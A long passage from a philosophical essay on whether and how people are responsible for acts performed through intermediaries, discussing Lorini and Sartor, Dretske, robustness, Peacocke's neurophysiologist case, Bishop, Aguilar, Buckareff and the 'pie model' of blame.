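*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) describes influence between these extremes by adding an assumption about how the second agent chooses. In its example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. The second person likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. The first person eats the apple. The second can still choose either remaining fruit, but if she follows her preferences she will eat the banana. If the first person had taken the pear instead, the second would have eaten the apple.

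Lorini and Sartor say that one agent influences another to do something if the first sees to it that every rational choice of the second will lead her to do it. They call a choice rational if it fits the chooser's preferences. The first agent therefore guarantees only that the second will eat the banana if she chooses rationally. She could still eat the pear, so the proof about simultaneous choices still holds. The first agent can influence the second by adding or removing options, or by changing what the options are worth through rewards and punishments.

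This account is rather broad for attributing outcomes. Lorini and Sartor borrow G. E. Moore's view of freedom, on which a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint is free by that test. The robber has changed the value of the clerk's options, as an employer does by doubling the pay for night work, so both have influenced a voluntary act. The account therefore does not draw the distinction Hart and Honoré wanted between these two cases.

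Lorini and Sartor went on to apply the idea to accomplices in *Influence and Responsibility* (2015). They define a kind of responsibility that an agent bears because he causes another agent's violation, and they believe it captures the core of accomplice liability. This is close to the opposite of Kadish's explanation that the law needs a separate category of accomplices because they do not cause the principal's act. The definition fits an instigator like Alice, who pays a thief, but it fits Judge Tally less well. The men he helped did not know of his telegram, so it can hardly have affected their preferences or their choice.

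### Dretske and the point where responsibility stops

Fred Dretske came close to Hart and Honoré's conclusion, though he thought that people can act freely even if their actions have sufficient causes. In "The Metaphysics of Freedom" (1992), he argued that when an intermediary acts intentionally, "the causal buck" stops with the intermediary, and responsibility stops there too. As Blomberg explains Dretske's view, someone whose words lead an avenger to kill a man could cause the death and be responsible for it, but could not be responsible for the avenger's act of killing.

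Hugh McCann objected to this view in 1993, and Blomberg considers his objection decisive. The division is hard to maintain in any case. The speaker's words led to the death only because the avenger decided to kill and then did so. If the words caused the death by that route, it is difficult to see how they were not also a cause of the decision and the killing. A defender of Dretske might borrow Davidson's point about Samantha and say that the words caused the avenger's finger to move without causing him to move it. That would protect the avenger's freedom, but his act would still have the speaker's words among its causes.

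Dretske also argued that causing a death is not always killing, because a person kills someone only if the death depends robustly on what the person does. The idea of robustness comes from David Lewis, who observed that an effect can depend on its cause more or less sensitively. One cause is more robust, or less sensitive, than another if it produces its effect in a wider range of nearby possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone. James Woodward took up the distinction in "Sensitive and Insensitive Causation".

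Two later accounts extend the idea to responsibility. Marius Usher (2020) holds that responsible agents control what they do in the sense that their intentions robustly cause the effects they intend. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) hold, roughly, that an agent is responsible for a result only if he is its causal source, meaning that his behaviour causes it more robustly than any other earlier event does. Because an intermediary has his own beliefs and desires and keeps adjusting to what happens around him, his intention will usually be a more robust cause of his act than anything someone else did to prompt it.

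### Ten circumstances

For example, Carla wants Victor dead. She has a gun, and she knows that Victor murdered Leo's brother, which Leo does not know. The evening might go in ten equally likely ways, numbered 1 to 10. If Carla shoots, Victor dies in circumstances 1 to 8. In 9 her gun jams, and in 10 her hand shakes. If she tells Leo the truth instead, he kills Victor only in circumstances 8, 9 and 10. In the other seven he goes to the police, or sees a patrol car outside Victor's house and turns back. If she does nothing, Victor lives.

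Suppose Carla tells Leo, the circumstance is 8, and Leo kills Victor. Her tip caused the death, since Victor would otherwise have lived, but it would have failed in seven circumstances out of ten. The gun would have failed in only two. Dretske could say that she merely caused Victor's death with the tip, whereas she would have killed him with the gun. Suppose also that once Leo has decided to kill Victor, he would succeed in nine circumstances out of ten. Then Leo's intention is more robust than Carla's tip, and for Deery and Nahmias he is the source of the death and she is not.

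Robustness does not distinguish acting through a gun from acting through another person. If Carla fires from so far away that she would hit Victor in only three circumstances, and she does hit him, few people would doubt that she killed him. Yet his death depends on her shot no more robustly than it depended on the tip. Blomberg makes a similar point with a murderer who uses absurdly complicated Rube Goldberg machines. Such a machine would fail if any small thing were out of place, but when it works, its builder has killed someone. The long shot is a bigger problem for Dretske and Usher than for Deery and Nahmias, who can reply that no other person's intention competes with Carla's when she shoots.

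An intermediary can also be very reliable. Blomberg mentions an avenger so strongly and stably disposed to take revenge that almost nothing would stop him, and notes that agreements and chains of command make people's behaviour dependable. If Carla told ten men instead of one, each with a grievance against Victor, the death could depend more robustly on her words than on any one man's intention. The council that ran the East German border was in roughly this position. The robustness accounts therefore cannot support a general rule that an intermediary's free act breaks attribution to the first agent, and at most explain why it often seems to.

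Now suppose Carla learns in advance that the circumstance is 8, and tells Leo because she knows he will kill Victor. The tip is no more robust than before, since it would still have failed in seven of the ten circumstances. But she can now be sure that Victor will die, which she could not be in the original example, even with the gun. The table adds the opposite case, in which a cause is robust but Carla foresees nothing.

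| What Carla does | Circumstances, out of ten, in which Victor would die | Chance of his death, as far as she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots, not knowing which circumstance obtains | 8 | 80% |
| Tells Leo, not knowing which circumstance obtains | 3 | 30% |
| Tells Leo, knowing that the circumstance is 8 | 3 | 100% |
| Presses what she takes for a light switch, which sets off a bomb under Victor's chair | 8 | almost none |

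Nearly everyone would hold Carla more responsible in the third case than in the last, but if responsibility depended on robustness, the reverse would be true. Blomberg concludes that foresight explains what these philosophers attribute to robustness. The two usually go together, because a cause that works in most circumstances is easier to predict, a connection Lewis had also noted. But when they don't, responsibility depends on whether the agent could intend and foresee that her action would lead to the death.

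Usher could reply that knowledge makes an agent's control more robust. If Carla always knows which circumstance she is in, she can shoot in 1 to 8 and tell Leo in 9 and 10, and Victor will die in all ten. His death then depends very robustly on her intention, but not robustly on the tip. Blomberg considers a similar plan, in which the first agent will shoot the victim if the avenger fails to kill him. He accepts that the intention may then be a robust cause of the death, though not necessarily of the avenger's act.

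This reply works only if Carla has another way of killing Victor. If she has the tip but no gun, her intention leads to his death in three circumstances, and she can do nothing in the other seven. When she learns that the circumstance is 8 and speaks, her intention is no more robust a cause than the tip, yet she seems just as responsible for what Leo does.

### Diana

Alfred Mele's story of Diana is an extreme version of this. Diana is a supremely intelligent being in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. From her complete knowledge of the universe and its laws, she works out that if she creates a particular zygote in a woman called Mary, it will grow into Ernie, a man with as much self-control as anyone could have. In thirty years he will deliberate rationally, judge it best to perform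 a certain action, and perform it, bringing about the event she wants.

Mele used the story to ask whether Ernie is responsible for what he does. Blomberg asks instead whether Diana is responsible, and supposes that the action is a killing. Her plan is extremely sensitive, since it would have failed if the universe had been slightly different. She still seems responsible for the killing, and Mele agrees that she is. She doesn't need a plan that would work in other possible worlds, because she knows which world is actual.

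Deery and Nahmias answer that a Diana of this kind was merely lucky. Blomberg accepts that she was lucky to have the opportunity but argues that once she knows about it, she can settle whether the killing happens. He also points out that in Deery and Nahmias's version of the story, Diana is a goddess who can control many other conditions in the universe and can design other agents to bring about the killing if Ernie does not. That makes her the most robust cause of the killing, so on their theory she is responsible for it and Ernie is not. This version does not help them with Mele's original Diana, who has only the one zygote and her knowledge.

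The story is limited as evidence about intermediaries because some philosophers think that Diana's planning deprives Ernie of his freedom, in which case he is not a free intermediary. Blomberg allows for this possibility and claims only that the story shows that responsibility is compatible with an extremely sensitive cause. Carla's more ordinary case avoids the problem because she did not create Leo and he could have gone to the police.

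Foresight cannot be all that matters either. When Carla takes the long shot, she thinks she will probably miss, but if she hits Victor she has still murdered him. Blomberg's principle covers an agent who foresees that her action will cause the outcome or is likely to. He offers it as a sufficient condition, so the long shot does not refute it, but it shows that a murderer need not expect to succeed. Carla fires in order to kill Victor, and that seems to be enough. If so, it is not obvious why she should need to be sure of Leo. If she tells him the truth hoping he will be the one man in three who takes revenge, and he is, she got what she was trying for, just as she did with the long shot.

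Knowledge may affect whether Carla killed Victor, as well as what she answers for. Lewis thought that people can kill through a chain of events if the chain is insensitive enough for them to predict. He was inclined to say of someone much better than he was at predicting sensitive chains that "you can kill in ways that I cannot." On that view, two people could tell Leo the same thing in the same circumstances, and only the one who knew what he would do would have killed Victor.

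## From 1979: second agents between an intention and the agent's own movements

Carla certainly spoke to Leo, whatever one decides about Victor's death. In 1979 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case in which it is doubtful whether the first agent did anything at all, because someone else's decision intervenes before her body moves.

A neurophysiologist can tell from the state of a patient's brain that she intends to raise her right arm. He decides to carry out her intention and stimulates the nerves from her brain to the muscles of that arm, which goes up just as she meant it to. Peacocke thought she had not raised it, and most philosophers who have written about the case agree.

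The case isolates the intermediary's choice better than the stories about assassins. Bernstein's gunman did not plan on waking anyone, and Leo might have gone to the police instead of killing Victor. The neurophysiologist does exactly what the patient intends, at the moment she intends it. If the rising of her arm is still not her action, the reason must be the neurophysiologist's involvement.

### The sensitivity condition

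Peacocke's case is a problem for an otherwise promising treatment of Davidson's climber, whose grip failed because the thought of letting go unnerved him. If the climber had wanted to pay the rope out slowly, or to free only his left hand, the thought would have unnerved him just as much and his grip would have failed in the same way, so his movement fitted his desire by luck. A sensitivity condition excludes his case by requiring that the movement depend on the particular content of the mental state behind it, so that if the agent had intended something slightly different, her body would have moved differently to match. According to Aguilar's *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (2020), the versions that later writers relied on came from Peacocke himself, David Lewis and Martin Davies.

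The neurophysiologist's patient meets this condition easily. If she had intended to raise her left arm, he would have seen that and stimulated the nerves on the left. If she had intended to raise the right arm only halfway, he would have stopped halfway. Her movements could follow her intentions more exactly than those of someone with a tremor, who nevertheless raises his own arm. (This assumes that the neurophysiologist would have matched her other intentions too. If he stimulated the nerves only because a raised right arm happened to suit him, her movement would not be sensitive and the case would be no harder than the climber's.)

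Peacocke's explanation was that agents must originate their own actions. He therefore added to the theory a requirement that the chain leading to intentional behaviour "should not run through the intentions of another person". He thought the sensitivity condition could deal with the remaining cases.

Myles Brand took the same line in his 1984 book *Intending and Acting*, where he claimed that nobody can perform someone else's action. That claim does not quite settle Peacocke's case. It implies that the neurophysiologist cannot perform the patient's action for her, but leaves open whether the patient acted at all. Aguilar's answer to the puzzle about Jones and Smith, that an action belongs to the person whose movement it is, does not help much either. The arm is the patient's, but whether the movement is hers in the relevant sense is the point in dispute.

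In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar objects that the ban is arbitrary because it does not explain what is wrong with such chains. A bolder causal theorist might accept that the patient did raise her arm. Aguilar mentions this option but sets it aside because he thinks the intuition against it is too strong.

### The assistant who holds the wires

John Bishop, author of *Natural Agency* (1989), called these chains heteromesial and argued that some of them are harmless. In his example, wires connect some of a patient's motor nerves, and an assistant's whole job is to hold the wires in place. The patient decides to wave, the signal travels through the wires, and her hand waves. The assistant holds the wires intentionally, and she could not have waved without him. Still, it is hard to deny that she waved, since he did what a healthy nerve would have done.

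Aguilar calls both the assistant and the neurophysiologist prosthetic agents because the action of each is a link in producing someone else's bodily movement. If the patient who has the assistant did wave, Peacocke's ban seems to exclude too much.

A defender of the ban could answer that it does not cover the assistant's case. The assistant holds the wires together whatever the patient intends. The causal chain runs through the wires, and his intention only keeps them in place. The neurophysiologist, by contrast, forms his intention because of the patient's.

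This is a fair distinction, but a small change to the example undermines it. Suppose the wires lie slightly apart, and a lamp lights up whenever a signal arrives from the patient's brain. The assistant presses the wires together each time he sees the lamp light up, without knowing which movement will follow. The patient's intention now causes the assistant's, just as in Peacocke's case. Yet the assistant seems to be no more than a slow switch, and it is still natural to say that the patient waved. The neurophysiologist is different because he knows which movement is in question and decides whether it will happen.

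Brand would presumably have rejected both versions. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, notes that Brand took every chain through a second agent's intentional action to undermine the first agent's agency, whereas Bishop did not. Brand was more permissive about machines. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, retells Brand's story of Richard, who can no longer clap his hands after an injury. Surgeons implant a device that restores the ability, but it contains a randomiser, so it does not always pass on the signals from his brain. Brand tentatively thought that when Richard's hands do clap, he claps them.

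It is odd to accept the randomiser and reject the conscientious assistant, and Brand's account of the right kind of causation gives little support for doing so. He held that the agent's intention must directly set off the neural process that leads to the movement, without first causing some other event that sets it off. The neurophysiologist's patient fails this test, because her intention causes his decision, which sets off the signals in her nerves. The assistant's patient appears to pass, since the signal is already on its way when it reaches the wires. So Brand's account seems to put the boundary where Bishop put it, between the neurophysiologist and the assistant.

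### Bishop on control

Bishop holds that deviant chains lack the control that agents normally have over their own bodies. An intermediary is preemptive if he takes that control away. Once the patient in Peacocke's case has formed her intention, she has nothing more to do, and whether any signal goes to her muscles is up to the neurophysiologist. She has at best indirect control over her own arm, rather like Ann's control over the parcel once the courier has it. The assistant with the wires does not take control away from the agent, and so is not preemptive.

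Bishop added that it makes no difference if the neurophysiologist adopts a general policy of matching the patient's intentions, since it is still up to him how her body moves. This strong claim implies that an intermediary can obey perfectly and still preempt the first agent's agency.

Bishop had to say what control consists of before he could turn the idea into a definition. His account was partly a reply to Harry Frankfurt, who had argued in 1978 that causal theories wrongly focus on events that may be over by the time the action begins. On Frankfurt's view, a movement is an action because the person guides it as it happens. When someone's pupils widen in fading light, a process in the body guides the change, but the person does not. Frankfurt thought that causal theories were open to examples like the climber because they leave a gap between the mental cause and the movement, in which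 anything might happen.

Bishop replied that an intention can keep causing a movement for as long as the movement lasts, and that this involves nothing mysterious. Engineers build servosystems, which keep an output near a target by measuring the error and correcting it. When a woman reaches for a cup, her motor system uses feedback from her eyes and muscles about where her hand is to correct its path until her fingers close on the handle. Bishop proposed that when an agent forms a basic intention, her motor system sets up a temporary servosystem whose function is to produce the intended movement. He thought control depended more on this sustained causation than on sensitivity.

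Servosystems can run through other people, though, so he also had to say whose system it was. He did this by asking where the information about the movement goes. On his definition, a person M performs a basic intentional action of a given type if and only if:

1. M has a basic intention to perform an action of that type.
2. This intention causes M to produce the behaviour that belongs to such an action, by a mechanism that meets the sensitivity condition. If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to M's central mental processes "if to anyone's."

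Both uses of "if" in the second clause are deliberate. Bishop could not require feedback for every action, because some movements, which philosophers call ballistic, happen too fast for the agent to correct once they have started. The words "if to anyone's" appear to allow for feedback that reaches nobody's mind, as when a reflex steadies a limb.

Bishop called this the "Final Breakthrough" because he believed it gave necessary and sufficient conditions for basic intentional action. In Peacocke's case, on Bishop's reading, the neurophysiologist monitors the arm and adjusts the stimulation, so the information returns to the neurophysiologist's mind and not to the patient's, and the patient does not act. Holding wires does not stop the information from reaching the patient, so the patient whose assistant holds the wires does act.

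Because Bishop exempts ballistic movements, his definition still admits a version of Peacocke's case. Suppose that the patient intends to flick a crumb off the table, and the neurophysiologist sends a single burst to the muscles of her finger. The flick is over before anyone could correct it. Neither of them gets feedback, so the feedback condition does not apply. The conditions on intention, causation and sensitivity are all met, so on Bishop's definition she flicked the crumb. Yet whether her finger moved was just as much up to the neurophysiologist as whether her arm went up. Bishop could insist that his definition requires M to *produce* the behaviour and that she did not produce the flick, but the definition was supposed to explain what it is to produce a behaviour.

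Bishop also considered helpers who put themselves at the agent's service. Buckareff, citing Bishop, describes helpers who have pledged always to do what enables the agent to achieve his goals, whatever their own wishes. They are like a reliable prosthesis, and share responsibility for the result with the agent.

This is hard to reconcile with Bishop's claim about the neurophysiologist who adopts a policy. A man with a policy of matching the patient's intentions and a man who has pledged to match them might send the same signals at the same moments for the rest of their lives. But the patient has a claim on the man who made the pledge. He would wrong her by stopping, while the other would only be changing his mind. A causal theory of action is not supposed to rely on such differences in what people owe. Bishop could reply that a pledge usually makes a person more dependable, which is a causal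 matter, but then a sufficiently firm policy should be enough too.

### Aguilar's objections

Aguilar thinks that Bishop's definition fails even on its own terms. His simplest argument, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, is that the neurophysiologist, who already carries the patient's intention to her arm, could also carry information about the arm back to her brain. Her mental processes would then receive the feedback, as the neurophysiologist's do, so where the signal goes would no longer distinguish this case from an ordinary movement.

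Bishop can hardly deny that a person can pass on information in this way, since an assistant who can relay signals from brain to arm can also relay them from arm to brain. The wording of the definition does not help him either. It requires the signal to reach the patient if it reaches anyone, and the signal does reach her. If that is enough, she raised her arm, and the condition fails to exclude the case Bishop designed it to exclude. Aguilar adds that someone who thinks of agents as systems, as Bishop does, has no obvious reason not to treat the patient and the neurophysiologist as parts of one larger system.

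The objection seems right about the definition, but it doesn't seem to refute Bishop's underlying idea. Suppose the arm drifts towards a lamp, and the neurophysiologist faithfully reports this to the patient. She forms the intention to pull it back, but he still decides whether it moves. The information doesn't help her unless she can use it without his permission, and the definition mentions only where the information goes.

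Aguilar's next objection works without an intermediary. Feedback can come from outside the body, since people often watch what their hands are doing. In an experiment that T. I. Nielsen published in 1963, participants saw another person's hand move just as their own did, and they firmly believed that they were watching and guiding their own. Aguilar imagines mirrors and false images that give an agent visual information she uses to control her movements. A woman with a numb arm might steer it by a picture that she takes to be of her own hand but that is really a recording. If the arm happens to end up where she intended, it got there by accident, even though her intention caused the movement, the movement is of the right kind, and the feedback went only to her.

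Her arm may well respond to her intentions in a general way, even though the recording misleads her about where it is and would not change if she intended something else. The obvious fix is to require that the feedback come from the movement itself. Aguilar replies that this raises a problem familiar from the theory of knowledge, because information can also come from the right source in the wrong way. For example, the woman's movement might switch on the recording, and so cause what she sees without her seeing the movement.

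He also asks whether the intention that starts a movement is the one that guides it to the end. If it is, Bishop must explain how a mental state can remain the same state throughout a changing movement. If not, he must explain how several intentions cooperate and respond to feedback between them. Aguilar thinks that the single-intention view is more plausible, but that Bishop does not defend it.

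Aguilar pressed the point further in 2020 by asking what receives the feedback, processes it and sends out corrections. An intention is a single mental state and does not seem capable of all this. The temporary servosystem is a better candidate, but the same question arises about which part of it receives the feedback, and then about that part in turn. The remaining candidate is what Bishop calls the agent's central mental processes. Bishop says very little about these, and he introduced them specifically to deal with second agents. If nobody can say what they are, they look like a miniature agent inside the agent. Bishop had spent much of his career trying to avoid that result, since he wanted to explain agency without appealing to agents as a special kind of cause.

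Bishop's definition implies that the patient does not act, because the feedback goes to the neurophysiologist's central processes instead of hers. If "central processes" only means "whatever in a person exercises control", the definition amounts to the claim that the person in control is the one who acts. That may well be true, but it adds nothing to what Peacocke could have said in 1979.

Aguilar also raises a problem about how an intention matches a movement. People constantly adjust their movements, so an intention that specified every detail would no longer fit after the first adjustment. An intention vague enough to survive the adjustments would fit many different movements and could not pick out the one being guided. The difficulty becomes practical when there is a second agent in the chain. A patient who intends to raise her arm has usually not settled its speed or path, and her own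 motor system normally supplies these details. When the neurophysiologist supplies them, he makes choices that her intention neither requires nor forbids.

Aguilar does not conclude that causal theories are hopeless. He finds Frankfurt's alternative vague about how guidance works in the physical world, and he thinks people who reject causal mechanisms are worse placed to explain it.

### Reliability

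His own proposal appeals to reliability, first in "Agential Systems, Causal Deviance, and Reliability", a chapter in the 2010 collection *Causing Human Actions*, and again in *Basic causal deviance, action repertoires, and reliability* (2012). As Yashin describes it, one first identifies the agent's repertoire, the types of action she can perform, by examining the mechanisms that enable her to perform them. A movement that comes about in some other way is deviant. The climber can open his hand at will, but trembling with fright is not the mechanism by which he does so.

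Yashin thinks the approach is broadly right but unfinished, because Aguilar does not explain how to tell which mechanisms support a given type of action. Joshua Shepherd gives a more detailed version. He considers a range of circumstances in which the agent might have had the same intention. He requires that the intention be general enough for her to succeed at similar things in similar situations, and that the route from intention to result work regularly enough across those circumstances.

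Reliability offers an attractive explanation of why some prosthetic agents, such as the wire-holding assistant, are harmless. While he holds the wires, the patient's hand waves whenever she intends it to. Peacocke's neurophysiologist steps in only once, so he is not part of any mechanism by which his subject regularly moves. But if he came every day and never failed, it is hard to see how a reliability theorist could still exclude him. Perhaps he should be included, but neither Peacocke nor Bishop wanted that result.

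Reliability is also a doubtful requirement for basic action, as robustness was for killing. A woman recovering from a stroke may try twenty times to lift a finger and succeed once, and most people would say that she lifted it that time. Brand's judgement about Richard and his randomiser supports the same conclusion. A defender can reply that what matters is whether the successful attempt used the normal route, not how often attempts succeed. But then the requirement is some kind of normal route, and reliability only helps to identify it.

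Yashin tests these ideas on brain–computer interfaces, devices that translate brain activity into commands for a computer. In these devices, a real mechanism takes the place of Peacocke's imaginary neurophysiologist. Some users report that they do not have to issue commands. A woman paralysed in all four limbs said that she came to control a robotic arm automatically, and the first person to use Neuralink's implant said that he just thought about where he wanted the cursor to go. If these self-reports are accurate, moving a cursor can be as basic for such users as moving a finger is for other people.

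Yashin then imagines three interfaces that succeed equally often. In each case, a user means to select a picture on a screen, and the interface selects it:

- The interface was about to miss the user's intention, but he happened to blink, and the electrical disturbance from the blink tipped the reading the right way.
- The program that classifies his brain activity made an error, and an unrelated error elsewhere in the program cancelled it out.
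- The interface is almost perfect, but its designer has attached a module that sometimes swaps one command for another. On this occasion the module tried to swap the command and failed.

Yashin judges that the user selected the picture in the third case but not in the first two, where he succeeded by luck. The user could not tell the cases apart, and their success rates are the same. In the case of the cancelled errors, the fault lies within the system through which he acts, while the module is an outside disturbance that happened to have no effect. Yashin concludes that a theory of action needs a way to decide where the acting system ends. This question does not arise for ordinary movements, because the system is the human body.

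With prosthetic agents, we do have to ask whether the agent belongs to the system by which the patient moves, because the answer affects the verdict. If the neurophysiologist belongs to that system, his decisions are among its workings. If he is outside it, he can be an obstacle who stands aside, like the failed module, and the movement can be entirely hers. We can't determine from Yashin's examples which he is, because they involve malfunctions, whereas the neurophysiologist is working perfectly and making his own decisions.

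### Starting and guiding

For Andrei Buckareff (2025), whether a causal process is an exercise of someone's agency depends on whose goals direct it. The process must meet two conditions, both called "endogenous" because what starts or guides the process must come from within the agent. The endogenous initiation condition requires that the process begin with the agent acquiring an intention in response to reasons, not by accident. The endogenous guidance condition requires that she then guide the process until she has carried out the intention, by continuing to respond to what happens in and around her. Peacocke's patient meets the initiation condition, since the intention to raise her arm was her own, but she does not guide what follows.

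Buckareff uses the account against an argument about free will. Derk Pereboom imagines a Professor Plum who is about to deliberate about whether to murder Ms White. Just before he begins, a team of neuroscientists presses a button that makes him reason more selfishly, and they know that he will then decide to kill her. Pereboom holds that Plum is an agent but is not responsible, and asks how he differs from anyone else whose decisions have causes beyond their control. Buckareff answers that this Plum does not decide at all. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the route from that intention to his intention to kill runs through the neuroscientists' intentions, just as the route from the patient's intention to the movement of her arm runs through the neurophysiologist's.

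One might object that the neurophysiologist wants what his patient wants, whereas Plum wants to settle a question and the neuroscientists want a particular answer. Buckareff replies that the intentions need not match. Suppose Maria intends to give money to Oxfam. Mary, a neuroscientist, intends only that Maria give to some famine charity, and intervenes in Maria's brain to make sure she does. The chain is still deviant, even though their intentions differ.

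Buckareff supports this with the view that the powers at work in a causal process determine what kind of process it is. Giving a poisoned man the antidote, for example, turns a poisoning into the neutralising of a poison. He argues that adding another agent's powers of control likewise turns a process into something other than the first agent's action. But the assistant who holds the wires also adds his powers to the process, so the principle by itself would rule out the first agent's action in his case as well as in the neuroscientists' case. Buckareff therefore also relies on a distinction between helping an agent to carry out her intentions and making her serve one's own.

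He draws that distinction with a prosthesis. In his example, Plum has damage to a part of the brain he needs to make decisions, and surgeons implant a device that replaces the missing pathways. The device has no goals. Whenever Plum is uncertain and means to resolve his uncertainty, it becomes active and enables him to make up his mind. The neuroscientists, by contrast, are not helping Plum to make up his mind, because they have already chosen the result.

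It does not follow that machines are always harmless and people always suspect. A neurosurgeon might implant a device programmed to carry out a patient's intentions when they agree with the surgeon's own. Buckareff argues that if this device intervenes, the patient does not act, even though the device is not an agent, because it is carrying out its designer's intentions by proxy. A programmed device can therefore preempt someone as effectively as a person can. (Others have since had to ask whether software that chooses its own steps is a proxy, a prosthesis or something else.)

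Whether a device is a proxy depends on whether its designer's intentions leave the choice of movement to the patient, not just on whether the device carries those intentions out. The engineers who designed Plum's prosthesis also had intentions, which the device carries out whenever it works. But they intended Plum to decide for himself, whereas the surgeon intended the patient to do only what the surgeon approved.

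Pereboom points out that ordinary events, such as the news that their team has lost, can make people more selfish for a moment, and that they remain agents. Buckareff agrees, and explains that in such cases nobody who intends a particular outcome is producing or guiding the person's deliberation. But a friend could pass on the bad news in order to make someone selfish, knowing precisely what he will then decide. Carla was in that position when she told Leo about Victor, knowing that he would take revenge. If a foreseen and intended influence were enough to destroy agency, Leo would not have acted when he killed Victor, which is absurd. Buckareff is not committed to this, because he confines his argument to direct manipulation of the brain and leaves less direct kinds open. He then needs some reason why interfering with someone's neurons is different from telling him something. The likeliest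 is that Leo can consider what Carla says and reject it, while Plum cannot do this when the button is pressed.

### A helper who could refuse

The accounts differ most about an intermediary who always obeys but is free to refuse. Suppose that an injury has cut the nerves to Nina's right arm. Omar watches a monitor that shows how she intends to move the arm, and he stimulates the nerves accordingly. Nina knows about the arrangement and agreed to it. She can see and feel her arm, and Omar watches it too. He has complied every time for ten years, though he could always have refused. This morning she intended to raise her arm, and it went up.

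| Account | What the verdict depends on | Did Nina raise her arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Peacocke and Brand | Whether the chain runs through another person's intentions | No |
| Bishop | Whether the movement was up to her, and whose mind received the feedback | No, going by his remarks on control; yes, going by his definition |
| Aguilar's reliability view | Whether the arm moved by a mechanism that belongs to her repertoire | Probably yes |
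| Buckareff | Whether she both started and guided the process | Yes, if Omar is serving her goals |

For Peacocke and Brand, Omar's obedience is irrelevant. He forms an intention in response to hers and acts on it, so the chain is of the kind they forbid, and another ten years of obedience would not change that. Nor would it matter to them if he were unable to refuse, since a man who stimulated the nerves under hypnosis would still be acting on his own intention.

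Bishop gives two answers. He said that a neurophysiologist with a general policy of matching the patient's intentions still decides how the patient's body moves, and Omar is like that neurophysiologist. But Nina meets Bishop's definition, because her intention caused the movement, her arm would have moved differently if she had intended something else, and the feedback reached her mind as well as Omar's. If Omar has pledged his services, then on Bishop's third line of thought he resembles a prosthesis and shares responsibility with Nina.

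A reliability theorist has no obvious reason to care that Omar could refuse. Nerves can fail too, and Omar has been more reliable than many of them. For the theorist, the question is whether he has become part of the means by which Nina moves, and after ten years he presumably has.

On Buckareff's view, whether Nina raised her arm depends on why Omar complies. His guidance condition rules out control by an outside agent, especially where the first agent is not knowingly cooperating, but Nina is knowingly cooperating. If Omar sets his own wishes aside and simply does what she intends, he is like the prosthesis, and she raised her arm. If he has complied for ten years only because everything she intended happened to suit him, he would resemble the device that carries out a patient's intentions when its designer approves of them, and Nina would not have raised her arm this morning or on any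 other day. Nina could not tell these two cases apart, and Omar sends the same signals in both.

Some philosophers will find that last result hard to accept, since it makes the truth about Nina's most ordinary movements depend on Omar's private motives. But those motives would make a difference to her movements if circumstances changed. The Omar who serves her would let her write a letter disinheriting him, while the self-interested one would stop her, because he lets her arm follow her intentions only within limits he has set. The sensitivity condition can therefore distinguish the two cases if it covers intentions Nina has never had.

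Even the willing Omar probably has limits. If Nina intended to throw a plate at a visitor, he would normally refuse to help, as a decent person in his position should. His readiness to refuse would make her arm less sensitive to her intentions than a healthy arm, but it is hard to believe that she therefore did not raise it at breakfast. The natural compromise is to let the verdict vary with the movement. Omar is a slow switch, like the assistant with the lamp, when he does not stop to consider, but when he does, as with the plate, the movement is up to him in the sense that worried Bishop. None of the four accounts includes this compromise, though Bishop's is the easiest to adapt.

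If Omar does consider and lets the plate fly, then on Peacocke's verdict Nina did not throw it, and since she moved no other part of her body, she seems to have done nothing except intend. People do not usually have to answer for bare intentions, but most of us would want an explanation from her as well as from Omar. One solution is to count her intending as a mental action. Yashin notes that some philosophers already treat acting through a brain–computer interface as a mental action that has effects through a machine, although he thinks that practised users no longer perform a separate mental action. If Nina knows that Omar acts on whatever the monitor shows, forming an intention is a way of getting him to move her arm, and throwing the plate becomes a non-basic action at most. That would put her in nearly the same position as Ann with her courier, except that Ann can intend to send a parcel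 and then decide not to ask anyone, whereas Nina's intention appears on the monitor as soon as she forms it.

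## From 1985: moral responsibility for what another freely does

Nina's helper could have kept the plate on the table. If he thought about it and let it fly, and Nina also owes the visitor an explanation, then she is answerable for something another person freely did. Some philosophers have held that this is impossible. In 1948, Hywel D. Lewis (not David Lewis, who wrote about sensitive causes) wrote that nobody can be responsible "in the properly ethical sense" for what another person does, and he considered this ethical principle especially certain.

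Blomberg quotes the remark and suspects that Lewis was mainly worried about luck. Lewis did not want mere "outward action" to affect our estimate of anyone's moral worth. But that worry would keep a gunman from being responsible for the death of the man he shoots as much as it would keep an instigator from being responsible for her accomplice's crime, because the gunman cannot control the bullet once he has fired. The worry therefore gives no reason to treat an intervening person differently from a bullet.

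Feinberg defended a narrower principle, that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt", meaning that nobody becomes guilty through the faults of someone else's will. Blomberg accepts this. Anyone who blames an instigator blames her for her own bad intention, and the dispute is about how much she is answerable for because of it. Gardner thought that a person is responsible for justifying her own actions, which include her contributions to what other people do. Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, calls responsibility for such a contribution complicity and distinguishes it from co-responsibility. A getaway driver who is merely complicit is to blame for helping a murderer, while one who is co-responsible is to blame for the murder itself.

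### Blame as a fixed quantity

Michael Zimmerman's 1985 article "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" addresses how an intermediary affects the first agent's responsibility. Blomberg cites it to support his view that what matters is whether the first agent could intend and foresee the outcome. He also lists Zimmerman among the critics of what he calls the "pie model", on which each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame to be divided among the people responsible. On that model, if the intermediary deserves all the blame for a killing, none is left for the person who got him to do it.

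The model has strange consequences. If a woman pushed a man off a bridge, and the police discovered a month later that a friend was pushing beside her, her blame would turn out to be half what everyone thought, although nothing had changed about what she did, wanted or knew. If a hundred people committed a murder together, each would bear one per cent of the blame. More plausibly, a person's blame depends on her own conduct and state of mind and on her relation to the outcome. Garcia-Godinez (2026) similarly argues in *Proxy Responsibility* that when a gang kills someone, each member is to blame for the killing and not just for his own part in it, and that sharing responsibility does not mean taking 50 per cent each.

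The model may appeal partly because people can divide compensation. If two vandals owe a shopkeeper £1,000 for a window, whatever one pays reduces what the other owes, but blaming one doesn't reduce the blame the other deserves.

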